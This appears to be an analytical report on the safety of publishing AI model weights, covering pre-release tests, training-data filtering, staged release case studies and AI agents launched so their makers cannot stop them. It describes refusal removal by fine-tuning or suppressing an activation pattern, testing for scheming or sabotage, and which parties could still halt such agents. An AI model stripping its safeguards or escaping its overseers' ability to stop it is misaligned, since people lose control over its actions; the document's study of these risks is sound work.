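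In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged its model against a "moving target", using its own framework and without outside oversight. SecureBio's part in the tests partly answers this objection, but OpenAI still chose the standard and made the decision. Özcan and colleagues also report that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release, which supports OpenAI's decision to test such a version beforehand. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

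### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills, harmful requests in general, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access to the model. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested the model's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs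 that the model might scheme against its operators or sabotage their work.

Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, where that was the question, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

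Thinking Machines used more outside testers than OpenAI, but its account describes a less severe worst case. It trained Inkling to stop refusing requests, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. A well-funded attacker could do both. Thinking Machines summarises its results without giving scores, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to the models that outperformed it. The company acknowledges that it hasn't decided what evidence should justify wider access, or what should make it stop.

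### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A safeguard would last longer if the model had no dangerous knowledge to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training text in two stages to try to produce models that had never learned about biological threats.

1. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list related to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents passed and stayed in.
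2. A small AI model could then read the flagged documents and remove only those that were really about the subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. When the models trained on filtered text had to judge possible answers one at a time, they did no better than chance on questions about biological threats. They did as well as the other model on unrelated subjects.

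The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. They withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about related biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is still a small obstacle for someone with the right data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be harder to get. The collection they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

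Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both supplied the information and retrained the model. Filtering also seems unsuited to general bad behaviour, such as abusive language, because models that have seen little of it can be worse at recognising and refusing it. In hacking, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

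Removing only part of the biology material from a model's training data may not reduce its ability in biology. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology collections by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without these cuts, and found no substantial difference in biology.

Newer methods are more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*,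 added training that suppressed medical knowledge. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

All these models are much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Rathi and Radford found that filtering suppressed knowledge more strongly in larger models, but that restoring the knowledge also took less effort relative to the original training. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a more capable model might also work out by reasoning what its developer had left out. Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, for example, was trained on genetic data that excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research had not established how well this safeguard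 resists tampering in such models.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, raises the separate objection that a government could use the same filters to keep historical events or political views out of a model. Developers can partly answer this by publishing a list of the subjects they removed, without the dangerous text, and letting outsiders check for other gaps.

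Training data has to be filtered before training begins, so a developer that wants to publish a model should plan for release before then. If release tests later show a dangerous level of knowledge, the cheapest lasting fix may be to retrain the model from scratch.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from existing tools and models. The argument from marginal risk depends on four premises.

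1. People can already get models that are about as dangerous.
2. The tests capture whatever makes a model more useful for harm.
3. The testers brought out nearly everything the new model could do.
4. Any small addition to the existing risk is acceptable.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which model the developer compares the new one with. OpenAI used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what attackers might get by tricking the hosted model. But a host can notice such attackers and cut them off, so a published model with the same score gives them more freedom. Thinking Machines avoided this problem by comparing its new model with others that people could already download.

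The second premise can fail even when two models score equally. One may run on cheaper hardware, make fewer mistakes or be easier to customise. Wallace and colleagues say they didn't measure such differences. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

Helpful-only versions and further training support the third premise, though they can't prove it. The fourth is more doubtful, because the existing risk may already be too high. On the test of practical biological knowledge that OpenAI used, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If all the leading models are dangerous, the newest isn't safe just because it is only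 slightly more capable. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

### Small steps that add up

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also let risk accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of small increases in risk can then add up to a large one that nobody approved. Wallace and colleagues warn of this, as do Tse and colleagues.

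Suppose each new release raises the risk of a serious attack by 3%, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. After five releases the risk is about 16% higher than at the start (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16), and after 24 it has doubled, although every developer can truthfully say that it added only 3%.

The tests may also be too imprecise to detect steps this small. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide. Test scores don't translate directly into risk, but with margins this wide, a developer can easily report "no clear difference" when there is one.

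Developers could instead compare every model with a fixed starting point. If they agreed to cap the total at 10% above that point, three releases that each raised the total by 3% would pass (9.3%), but a fourth would not (12.6%). The fourth developer might reasonably complain that the first three had used up the allowance. No company could enforce such a limit alone.

Defenders of open release argue that refusing to publish achieves little if a rival will soon publish something similar. This may be true for any single developer, but if all developers reason this way, together they cause the releases that each treats as inevitable.

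The stronger reply is that society's defences also improve between releases, partly because defenders use open models to find weaknesses and build tools. If better defences cut the risk by 3% after each release, total risk stays almost flat. If they cut it by 2%, total risk rises by about 5% over five releases instead of 16%. Tse and colleagues include this effect in their framework, which treats a release as unacceptable when the danger grows faster than society's ability to absorb it. By the same reasoning, a model that a company holds back today could become safe to publish later.

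But defences differ greatly between fields. A software company may be able to release a fix within days, while hospitals and vaccine makers need much longer to prepare for a new disease. Thinking Machines, which relies on this reply, says it still has to work out how to measure whether society is ready.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 a Chinese open model, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this prompted an industry campaign to defend open weights. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

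On July 24, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and many other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. They argue that open models let small companies and public institutions use advanced AI cheaply, keep markets competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

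In response to this risk, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. They add that closed models can be stolen, can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and, if there are only a few of them, can become single points of failure for everyone. They want policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

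Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied three days later in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

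Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell chips, computing services or software to people who run open ones. OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, but they signed a letter that could help their competitors.

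The two sides are closer than the accusations suggest, since neither wants a ban and both accept that publication is hard to reverse. For a developer, their most important difference is over when evidence of danger has to exist. Adding protections only after demonstrated harm can work for a hosted model, because the host can still change it, but a model whose weights have been published can't be recalled. Testing before release is therefore better suited to decisions about publishing weights. The letter praises rigorous evaluation, though it doesn't ask governments to require it.

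### Evidence for restricting a model

Caution can also go too far. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Withholding models makes businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies, whose systems they can't inspect or adapt. It is also not the only way to stop an attack. Banks can block payments, software companies can repair weaknesses and laboratories can refuse to supply dangerous materials.

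Part of the essay's evidence is out of date. In August 2025 it could describe the advantage that the best models gave criminals as negligible. Thinking Machines recounts that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers and could write working attacks without human guidance. But the essay's demand for evidence is still valid, and its proposal is close to Amodei's. If necessary, it would require leading developers to obtain outside tests before release, share the results with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision.

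A developer can apply the same standard to itself. If it withholds a model, it should name the danger, the test result that suggests it and the finding that would change the decision. Otherwise, "we need more evidence" can become a permanent excuse for protecting a product. Uncertainty still favours waiting when the possible harm is severe, but each month of delay also denies the model to people who would have used it well.

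### Opening models by tiers

Developers have options between publishing a model for everyone and keeping it entirely closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that they open each model as far as they can show to be safe. Most models could remain freely available. If a model exceeds agreed danger thresholds but has clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank restrict access to sensitive records. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open even partly.

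A developer can end a researcher's access to a model in a sandbox, but it can't reliably recall weights the researcher has downloaded, and a single leak would have the same effect as publication. The developer should therefore approve downloads only if it could tolerate a leak of that model, or if the institution receiving the weights can protect them as well as the developer can.

Tse and colleagues use a similar idea to define three risk zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have modified to cause harm, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release, reduces the risk and tests the model again. The co-authors include staff of Z.AI, an open-model developer whose own releases these rules could stop.

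Setting the thresholds between tiers is still the difficult part. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want government AI safety institutes to develop shared thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology. Until then, a developer can at least set its own limits before it sees the test results and have an outside tester confirm whether the model is within them. It should also leave a margin for what the tests missed.

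## Publishing weights step by step, and what followed

Tests before release can't reveal everything people will do with a model. A developer can learn more by widening access in steps, and it can reverse each step until it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and adds that the steps need not end in publication.

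### Five steps

| Step | What the developer learns | Who gains | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Which weaknesses defenders find with the model, and what misuse to expect | A few chosen organisations | Any account, or the whole service |
| Monitored general access | What ordinary users and criminals try to do | The public | Accounts, features or the service |
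| Hosted fine-tuning | How the model changes when users train it on their own data | Businesses and researchers with special data | The altered versions too, because they stay on its servers |
| Vetted access to the weights | How the model works inside, and how easily its safeguards come off | Approved researchers | Access, if the weights stay on its machines |
| Publication | Whatever outsiders choose to report | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

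As a first step, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences before the public got the model. Software researchers do something similar when they privately tell a company about a flaw before announcing it.

Hosted fine-tuning lets users adapt a model while the host monitors them and can cut them off. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness. Some research requires the weights themselves. For example, researchers studying open models discovered that they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single pattern in its internal activity.

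The fourth step is reversible only if the weights stay on the developer's machines, and they can leak even during a hosted stage. In 2022 Stability AI began offering Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as a hosted service before publishing its weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer should therefore secure the weights before the first step.

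Publishing a large model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth of processors. But they noted that small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. The cost of running a model is therefore a poor long-term safeguard.

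### GPT-2's nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text convincingly. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. In May it adopted a "staged release". It published four sizes of the model, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

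At each of these steps, unlike those in the table, OpenAI published weights. It could cancel the next release, but it couldn't recall weights it had already published.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how, between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, probably because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code for a serious attack.

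This monitoring was least useful for detecting skilled, well-funded groups, such as those backed by governments, because they don't plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues thought these groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model, but it couldn't tell what they had learned.

OpenAI also gave four research organisations access to the larger models, through a legal agreement, a secure interface or both. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, which made the company more willing to publish the full model. But the study measured only how convincing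 the text was, and a larger model might also need less human help to produce propaganda in bulk.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 10 of 1,000 articles are machine-written and a detector judges 95% of both kinds correctly, it will flag nine or ten of the machine-written articles, along with about 50 that people wrote.

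OpenAI published the full model anyway. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the model whether or not OpenAI published it. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it was completing its original plan partly to give the field a test case.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions to the August release. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, said that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because the model was easy to replicate, but might set a useful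 precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, praised the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

The discussion did change at least one decision. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated the model, intended to publish his version but decided against it after talking to researchers. Cohen's group published theirs, so his decision didn't keep the technology private.

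OpenAI found no serious misuse at any model size, so it's unclear from this case whether a staged release would reveal a real danger in time. But OpenAI showed that a developer can release a model in stages and publish its findings along the way.

### How staged release changed

Most leading companies now sell hosted access to their models instead of publishing the weights. For them, staged release usually means offering one model to a few users first, then admitting more users or adding features such as fine-tuning. The term has no agreed definition, so a company that promises a staged release should specify who gets access, when and under what conditions.

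In 2019, OpenAI tested weaker models before a stronger one. In the newer method, a developer tests the model whose weights it may publish, while it still controls that model. This gives the developer better evidence about the model's abilities and lets it stop if something goes wrong. But if it then publishes the weights, it loses the controls it had during the test.

### OpenAI's delay in 2025

On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch of the company's open model, planned for the following week. He said it needed more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to Gizmodo (2025). He gave no new date, and said that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back".

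OpenAI had finished its worst-case tests by the time it published the model, gpt-oss, in August. Altman didn't name the additional tests when he announced the delay, so it is unclear how much of the worst-case testing the company did during that time. People speculated online that the cause was a technical problem or Kimi K2, a strong Chinese model released on the day of the announcement, but OpenAI confirmed neither.

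When a company delays a release for safety, people may suspect a commercial motive. The company can address this by publishing a list of the remaining tests when it announces the delay, and the results when it releases the model.

### WizardLM-2 and the missing test

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 without running a required test for toxicity (insults, threats and similar output), then deleted it within hours. In an apology quoted in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), they said they hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before anyone published it. The researchers could evidently still upload the files without that approval. A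 developer could avoid this by making the upload technically impossible until a second team approves it, much as a multisig does for a payment.

OctoAI, a company that hosted WizardLM-2, soon had the testing firm Vijil run the missing kind of test on it and on Mixtral 8x22B, the public model from which Microsoft had made it. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of the toxicity tests and Mixtral passed 89.46%. On 50 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, WizardLM-2 failed two and Mixtral failed none. OctoAI wanted customers for WizardLM-2, and the tests didn't cover help with weapons or hacking. Still, the results suggest that Microsoft had withdrawn a model that was less toxic than one already available.

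Withdrawing the model ended Microsoft's distribution of it but, according to OctoAI, also drew a surge of interest from people who assumed the model must be toxic. More than two years later, in July 2026, one copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still recorded 9,808 downloads in a month. The *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models, lists no provider since November 18, 2026, which implies that someone was still serving the model 31 months after Microsoft deleted it.

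Microsoft would have had trouble objecting to the copies. The researchers had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute it, and the licensor can't revoke that permission. If the missing test had revealed a serious danger, the copies would have been just as hard to remove.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway created in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion online images and their captions. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University identified more than 3,000 suspected cases of child sexual abuse imagery in the index, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them (404 Media, 2024).

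LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline immediately. Eight months later, LAION released a new version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Removing the links did not change the models that developers had already trained on the index.

The Stanford researchers therefore also wanted hosts to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, "where feasible", according to Courthouse News. One of them, David Thiel, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering these models for download, which he expected would make them harder to find but not eliminate them.

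Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by two safety experts who had been questioning the hosts, presents the removal as an apparent response to their questions. Runway told reporters it was retiring research models it no longer maintained. In the month before the removal, people and programs downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times.

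The model remained available on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of versions derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. An identical copy also returned to Hugging Face. Its page, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, says the copy preserves the model for purposes such as testing older software. Runway's removal closed the most popular source and may have deterred some new users, but anyone who already had the model could keep using it.

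Retraining the model without the abuse images might not have solved the problem either. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. The Stanford researchers suggested that developers who train a model on erotic images should leave out all images of children. This advice came a year after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, too late to affect that model.

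### Evidence of harm by late 2026

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns child sexual abuse. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse images, up from 193 in 2024, and identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13. Several open video models came out that year, and the charity's analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately.

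Even so, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* concludes only that open video models "may" have contributed to the increase. The figures also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports. Offenders often work entirely offline and use small add-on files that alter a model's output. Some images carry hidden information about the model and add-ons that produced them, but offenders can delete it.

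The evidence on hacking is more recent. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to company-hosted models, so hosted models contributed too. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained speed, scale and persistence but no new abilities.

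Defenders have benefited too. Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month. These gains came from AI in general, and Horne didn't say how much open models contributed.

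Some benefits are easier to connect with published weights. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, models that check whether content breaks a written policy, and other developers can make similar tools. But the number of such tools doesn't show how many attacks they prevented.

To trace harm to one release, an investigator would have to identify the model, show that it helped and establish that the offender couldn't have done the same with another model. A host can search its logs for evidence of the first two, but a developer has no logs from private copies of its model. So a developer that hears of no misuse after publishing its weights has less reason to believe there was none than a host that has searched its logs and found none. Police and hotlines could improve the evidence by recording which model an offender used whenever they can tell, including hosted models.

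### What earlier steps can show about publication

| Evidence from an earlier step | Does it apply after publication? |
|---|---|
| The model did something dangerous | Yes, and altered copies may do more |
| Testers failed to make it do something dangerous | Only for the methods and resources they had |
| Defenders used it to repair their own systems | Yes, the repairs remain |
| Few users tried to misuse the hosted service | Partly, because criminals may have avoided a monitored service |
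| Filters and refusals stopped misuse | No, because users can remove them |
| Staff quickly blocked abusive accounts | No, because there are no accounts |
| Approved researchers behaved well | Very little, because strangers may behave differently |

A clean record among a few users can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people use a hosted model and none of them misuse it. By the rule of three, their record is consistent with a misuse rate of up to about 0.3%. If a million people then download the weights, 3,000 of them would misuse the model at that rate. The real number could be higher, since the developer chose the first 1,000 users and they knew the developer was watching.

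Developers can learn more from the hosted stages by running the requests that their safeguards blocked on a private version of the model without safeguards, and asking outside experts to judge the answers. If the answers would have given real help to someone planning an attack, the low rate of harm on the hosted service was due to its controls, and developers should keep the weights private. If the answers are useless even without safeguards, that result is relevant to the decision to publish, although people who download the model may later train it to do better.

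## Launching an AI agent that its maker cannot stop

A few developers have launched AI agents that they meant to have no way of stopping. Unlike a model with public weights, which does nothing until someone runs it, an agent with its own money can keep acting for months without further instructions. A developer who gives up the ability to stop such an agent therefore also has to predict its decisions.

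For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience of launching such agents and found that their main motive was trust. Investors in an agent's token may fear that its human managers will sell their holdings and disappear, but they can stop worrying about this if no person holds the keys. Developers destroy a contract's admin key for much the same reason, but users can read in advance what a contract will do, whereas users of an agent know only that nobody will interfere with it.

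### tee_hee_he's week of independence

In 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project linked to the blockchain research group Flashbots, launched an agent called tee_hee_he. It posted every 30 minutes from its own account on the social network X and could send and receive ether through its own Ethereum wallet.

The makers of tee_hee_he wanted to prove that no person was writing its posts. Nous Research contrasts it with Truth Terminal, a popular AI account whose operator copied the model's output to X by hand. Followers couldn't check whether the operator copied it faithfully. tee_hee_he ran in a trusted execution environment, which created the agent's passwords and private key without showing them to anyone. Outsiders could compare the published code with the hardware's record of which program was running. This was evidence that the makers could not post in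 the agent's name or take its money, but not that the agent would make sensible decisions.

The makers gave up these powers for only a week. The system would then reveal the account credentials to its administrator, who could take the account back or pass it to another AI. The makers could still end the experiment at any time by unplugging the one machine it ran on. The agent called a remote model through OpenRouter, which could also have cut the agent off.

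tee_hee_he's makers therefore suspended some of their control but did not renounce it. For their purpose this was enough, since outsiders could check during the week that nobody was interfering. A developer who wants to prove that no person is behind an agent doesn't need to give up control of it forever.

### Spore.fun's breeding agents

In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, launched Spore.fun, an experiment in artificial evolution. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) explains that earlier experiments of this kind ran in closed simulations, where new forms eventually stopped appearing. Spore.fun's agents instead had to survive on the open internet.

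Each agent issued a joke cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token did not reach that value in time, the agent was supposed to shut itself down. The rules allowed only agents to create agents, and people were meant to watch or trade tokens without giving the agents orders.

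In practice the developers intervened. Automated traders bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared and wiped out the first generation, so the developers twice wrote new defences. They also kept a kill switch. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that it automatically stopped an agent whose token had fallen in value for two weeks. Hu and Rong add that the developers could terminate any agent at will. The automatic rule responds to commercial failure, so it would not stop a profitable agent that was doing harm.

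The agents produced 13 descendants over four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

### Costanza

In 2026 Andrew Russell launched Costanza, a charity agent on the rollup Base. In his announcement, reproduced in AInauten's *Show HN*, he called it "an autonomous AI agent that can't be turned off". A smart contract holds Costanza's money. At regular intervals, it auctions the job of running the agent's model on sealed hardware and pays the winning bidder. The winner sends back the model's decision with a proof of which program produced it. The contract checks the proof and carries out the decision.

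Costanza can only donate, invest, change the commission it pays for referrals, or do nothing. It does not depend on any single machine, and the weights of its model, Hermes 4 70B, are public, so no company can withdraw them. Of the three projects, Costanza comes closest to a real renunciation of control.

### Who could still stop them

| | tee_hee_he | Spore.fun | Costanza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prove that no person wrote its posts | See whether agents would keep evolving on the open internet | Give money to charity |
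| What it could do | Post on X, and send and receive ether | Issue tokens, trade, post and create new agents | Donate, invest, change commissions or do nothing |
| What the maker gave up | Access to the accounts, for a week | Access to the agents' keys and routine decisions | The ordinary off switch |
| Who could still stop it | The makers, X and OpenRouter | The developers and, in part, X | Nobody at once, but it depends on several outsiders |

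Costanza needs money to pay for every decision, and operators who have the right hardware and think the payment worthwhile. It also depends on one cloud provider not changing the firmware, or basic software, of its machines, so a routine update could stop the agent unintentionally. Russell still approves new operators, so he could reject replacements if the existing ones left.

"Can't be turned off" is therefore an exaggeration, but nobody could rely on these dependencies to stop Costanza in an emergency. If it started making bad decisions tomorrow, a firmware update might not arrive in time, and existing operators might keep running the agent as long as it paid them. If it did stop, any money left in the contract could be stuck there.

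Most agents of this kind are easier to interrupt. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most of them fail when someone cuts off their data or their access to outside services. X can require a verified phone number from accounts that post automatically, limit how much they post, and suspend those it considers manipulative. But the companies that can interrupt agents this way have their own priorities, and they can't stop an agent that doesn't use their services.

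A maker can also give up one control over an agent and keep another. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a tiny agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain. On August 2, 2026, Suzuki irrevocably gave up the power to upgrade the agent's on-chain program. The agent still runs on a single computer, whose operator can halt it. Someone who checked only whether the program could be upgraded would wrongly conclude that nobody could stop the agent.

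The law may not be able to make up for a missing off switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines cases of AI harm, including 632 in which somebody could conceivably have stopped the system but nobody did. In 506 of these (80%), the missing element was legal authority. In cases involving AI agents or physical harm, it was usually technical. Parliaments can create legal authority after a disaster, but they can't add an off switch to an agent whose program its maker can no longer change.

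### A short list of harmless actions

Russell's main safeguard is the list of actions. The model can reach any conclusion, but the contract will carry out only the four actions on the list. If a donation can go only to charities the maker chose in advance, even a foolish donation reaches a charity.

Restricting what the contract can do has a large advantage over trying to make the model reliable. A developer can't prove that a language model will always choose well, but may be able to prove that a contract never pays anyone outside an approved list, whatever the model decides. The restriction also holds if the other protections fail. Someone who broke the hardware's seal and submitted a false decision could still choose only from the four permitted actions.

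*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of many coding agents built on the same AI model. A bad update to that AI model makes all the agents go wrong together, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. Removing the agents' destructive power helps, as does limiting which agents have it.

Actions that are harmless individually can do harm when repeated. Suppose a contract lets an agent lose at most 1% of its money a day. After 30 days of maximum losses the agent has 74% of its money left, but after a year of them it has less than 3%. The contract therefore also needs to limit losses over longer periods, and perhaps to halt spending after a large total loss.

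Some of Costanza's actions are also riskier than they look. An investment depends on outside contracts, which thieves can rob or owners can change. A higher commission gives people a stronger reason to recruit donors dishonestly. The maker has to judge each action by its worst possible result, including what other people might do in response.

The number of permitted actions is a poor guide to an agent's power, because a single action, such as posting a message, can be used to say anything. Truth Terminal obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen through its posts on X. Its fans then launched a token that it endorsed, whose value peaked at about $1 billion. Two people whom Hu and colleagues interviewed warned that an agent with a wallet and a social media account can quickly mobilise people and money. Judged by this ability, tee_hee_he had wider powers than Costanza's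 list of actions allows.

The safeguard makes Costanza much less useful. It can't hire an accountant, investigate a charity or pay for something its maker didn't foresee. A fixed list of charities also goes out of date as some close and better ones appear. If all the permitted choices are about equally good, an ordinary program that divided the money equally would do almost as well without the risk. The AI is worth having only if some choices are much better than others and all of them are acceptable. Choosing among sound charities may meet this condition, but trading, hiring or negotiating rarely does.

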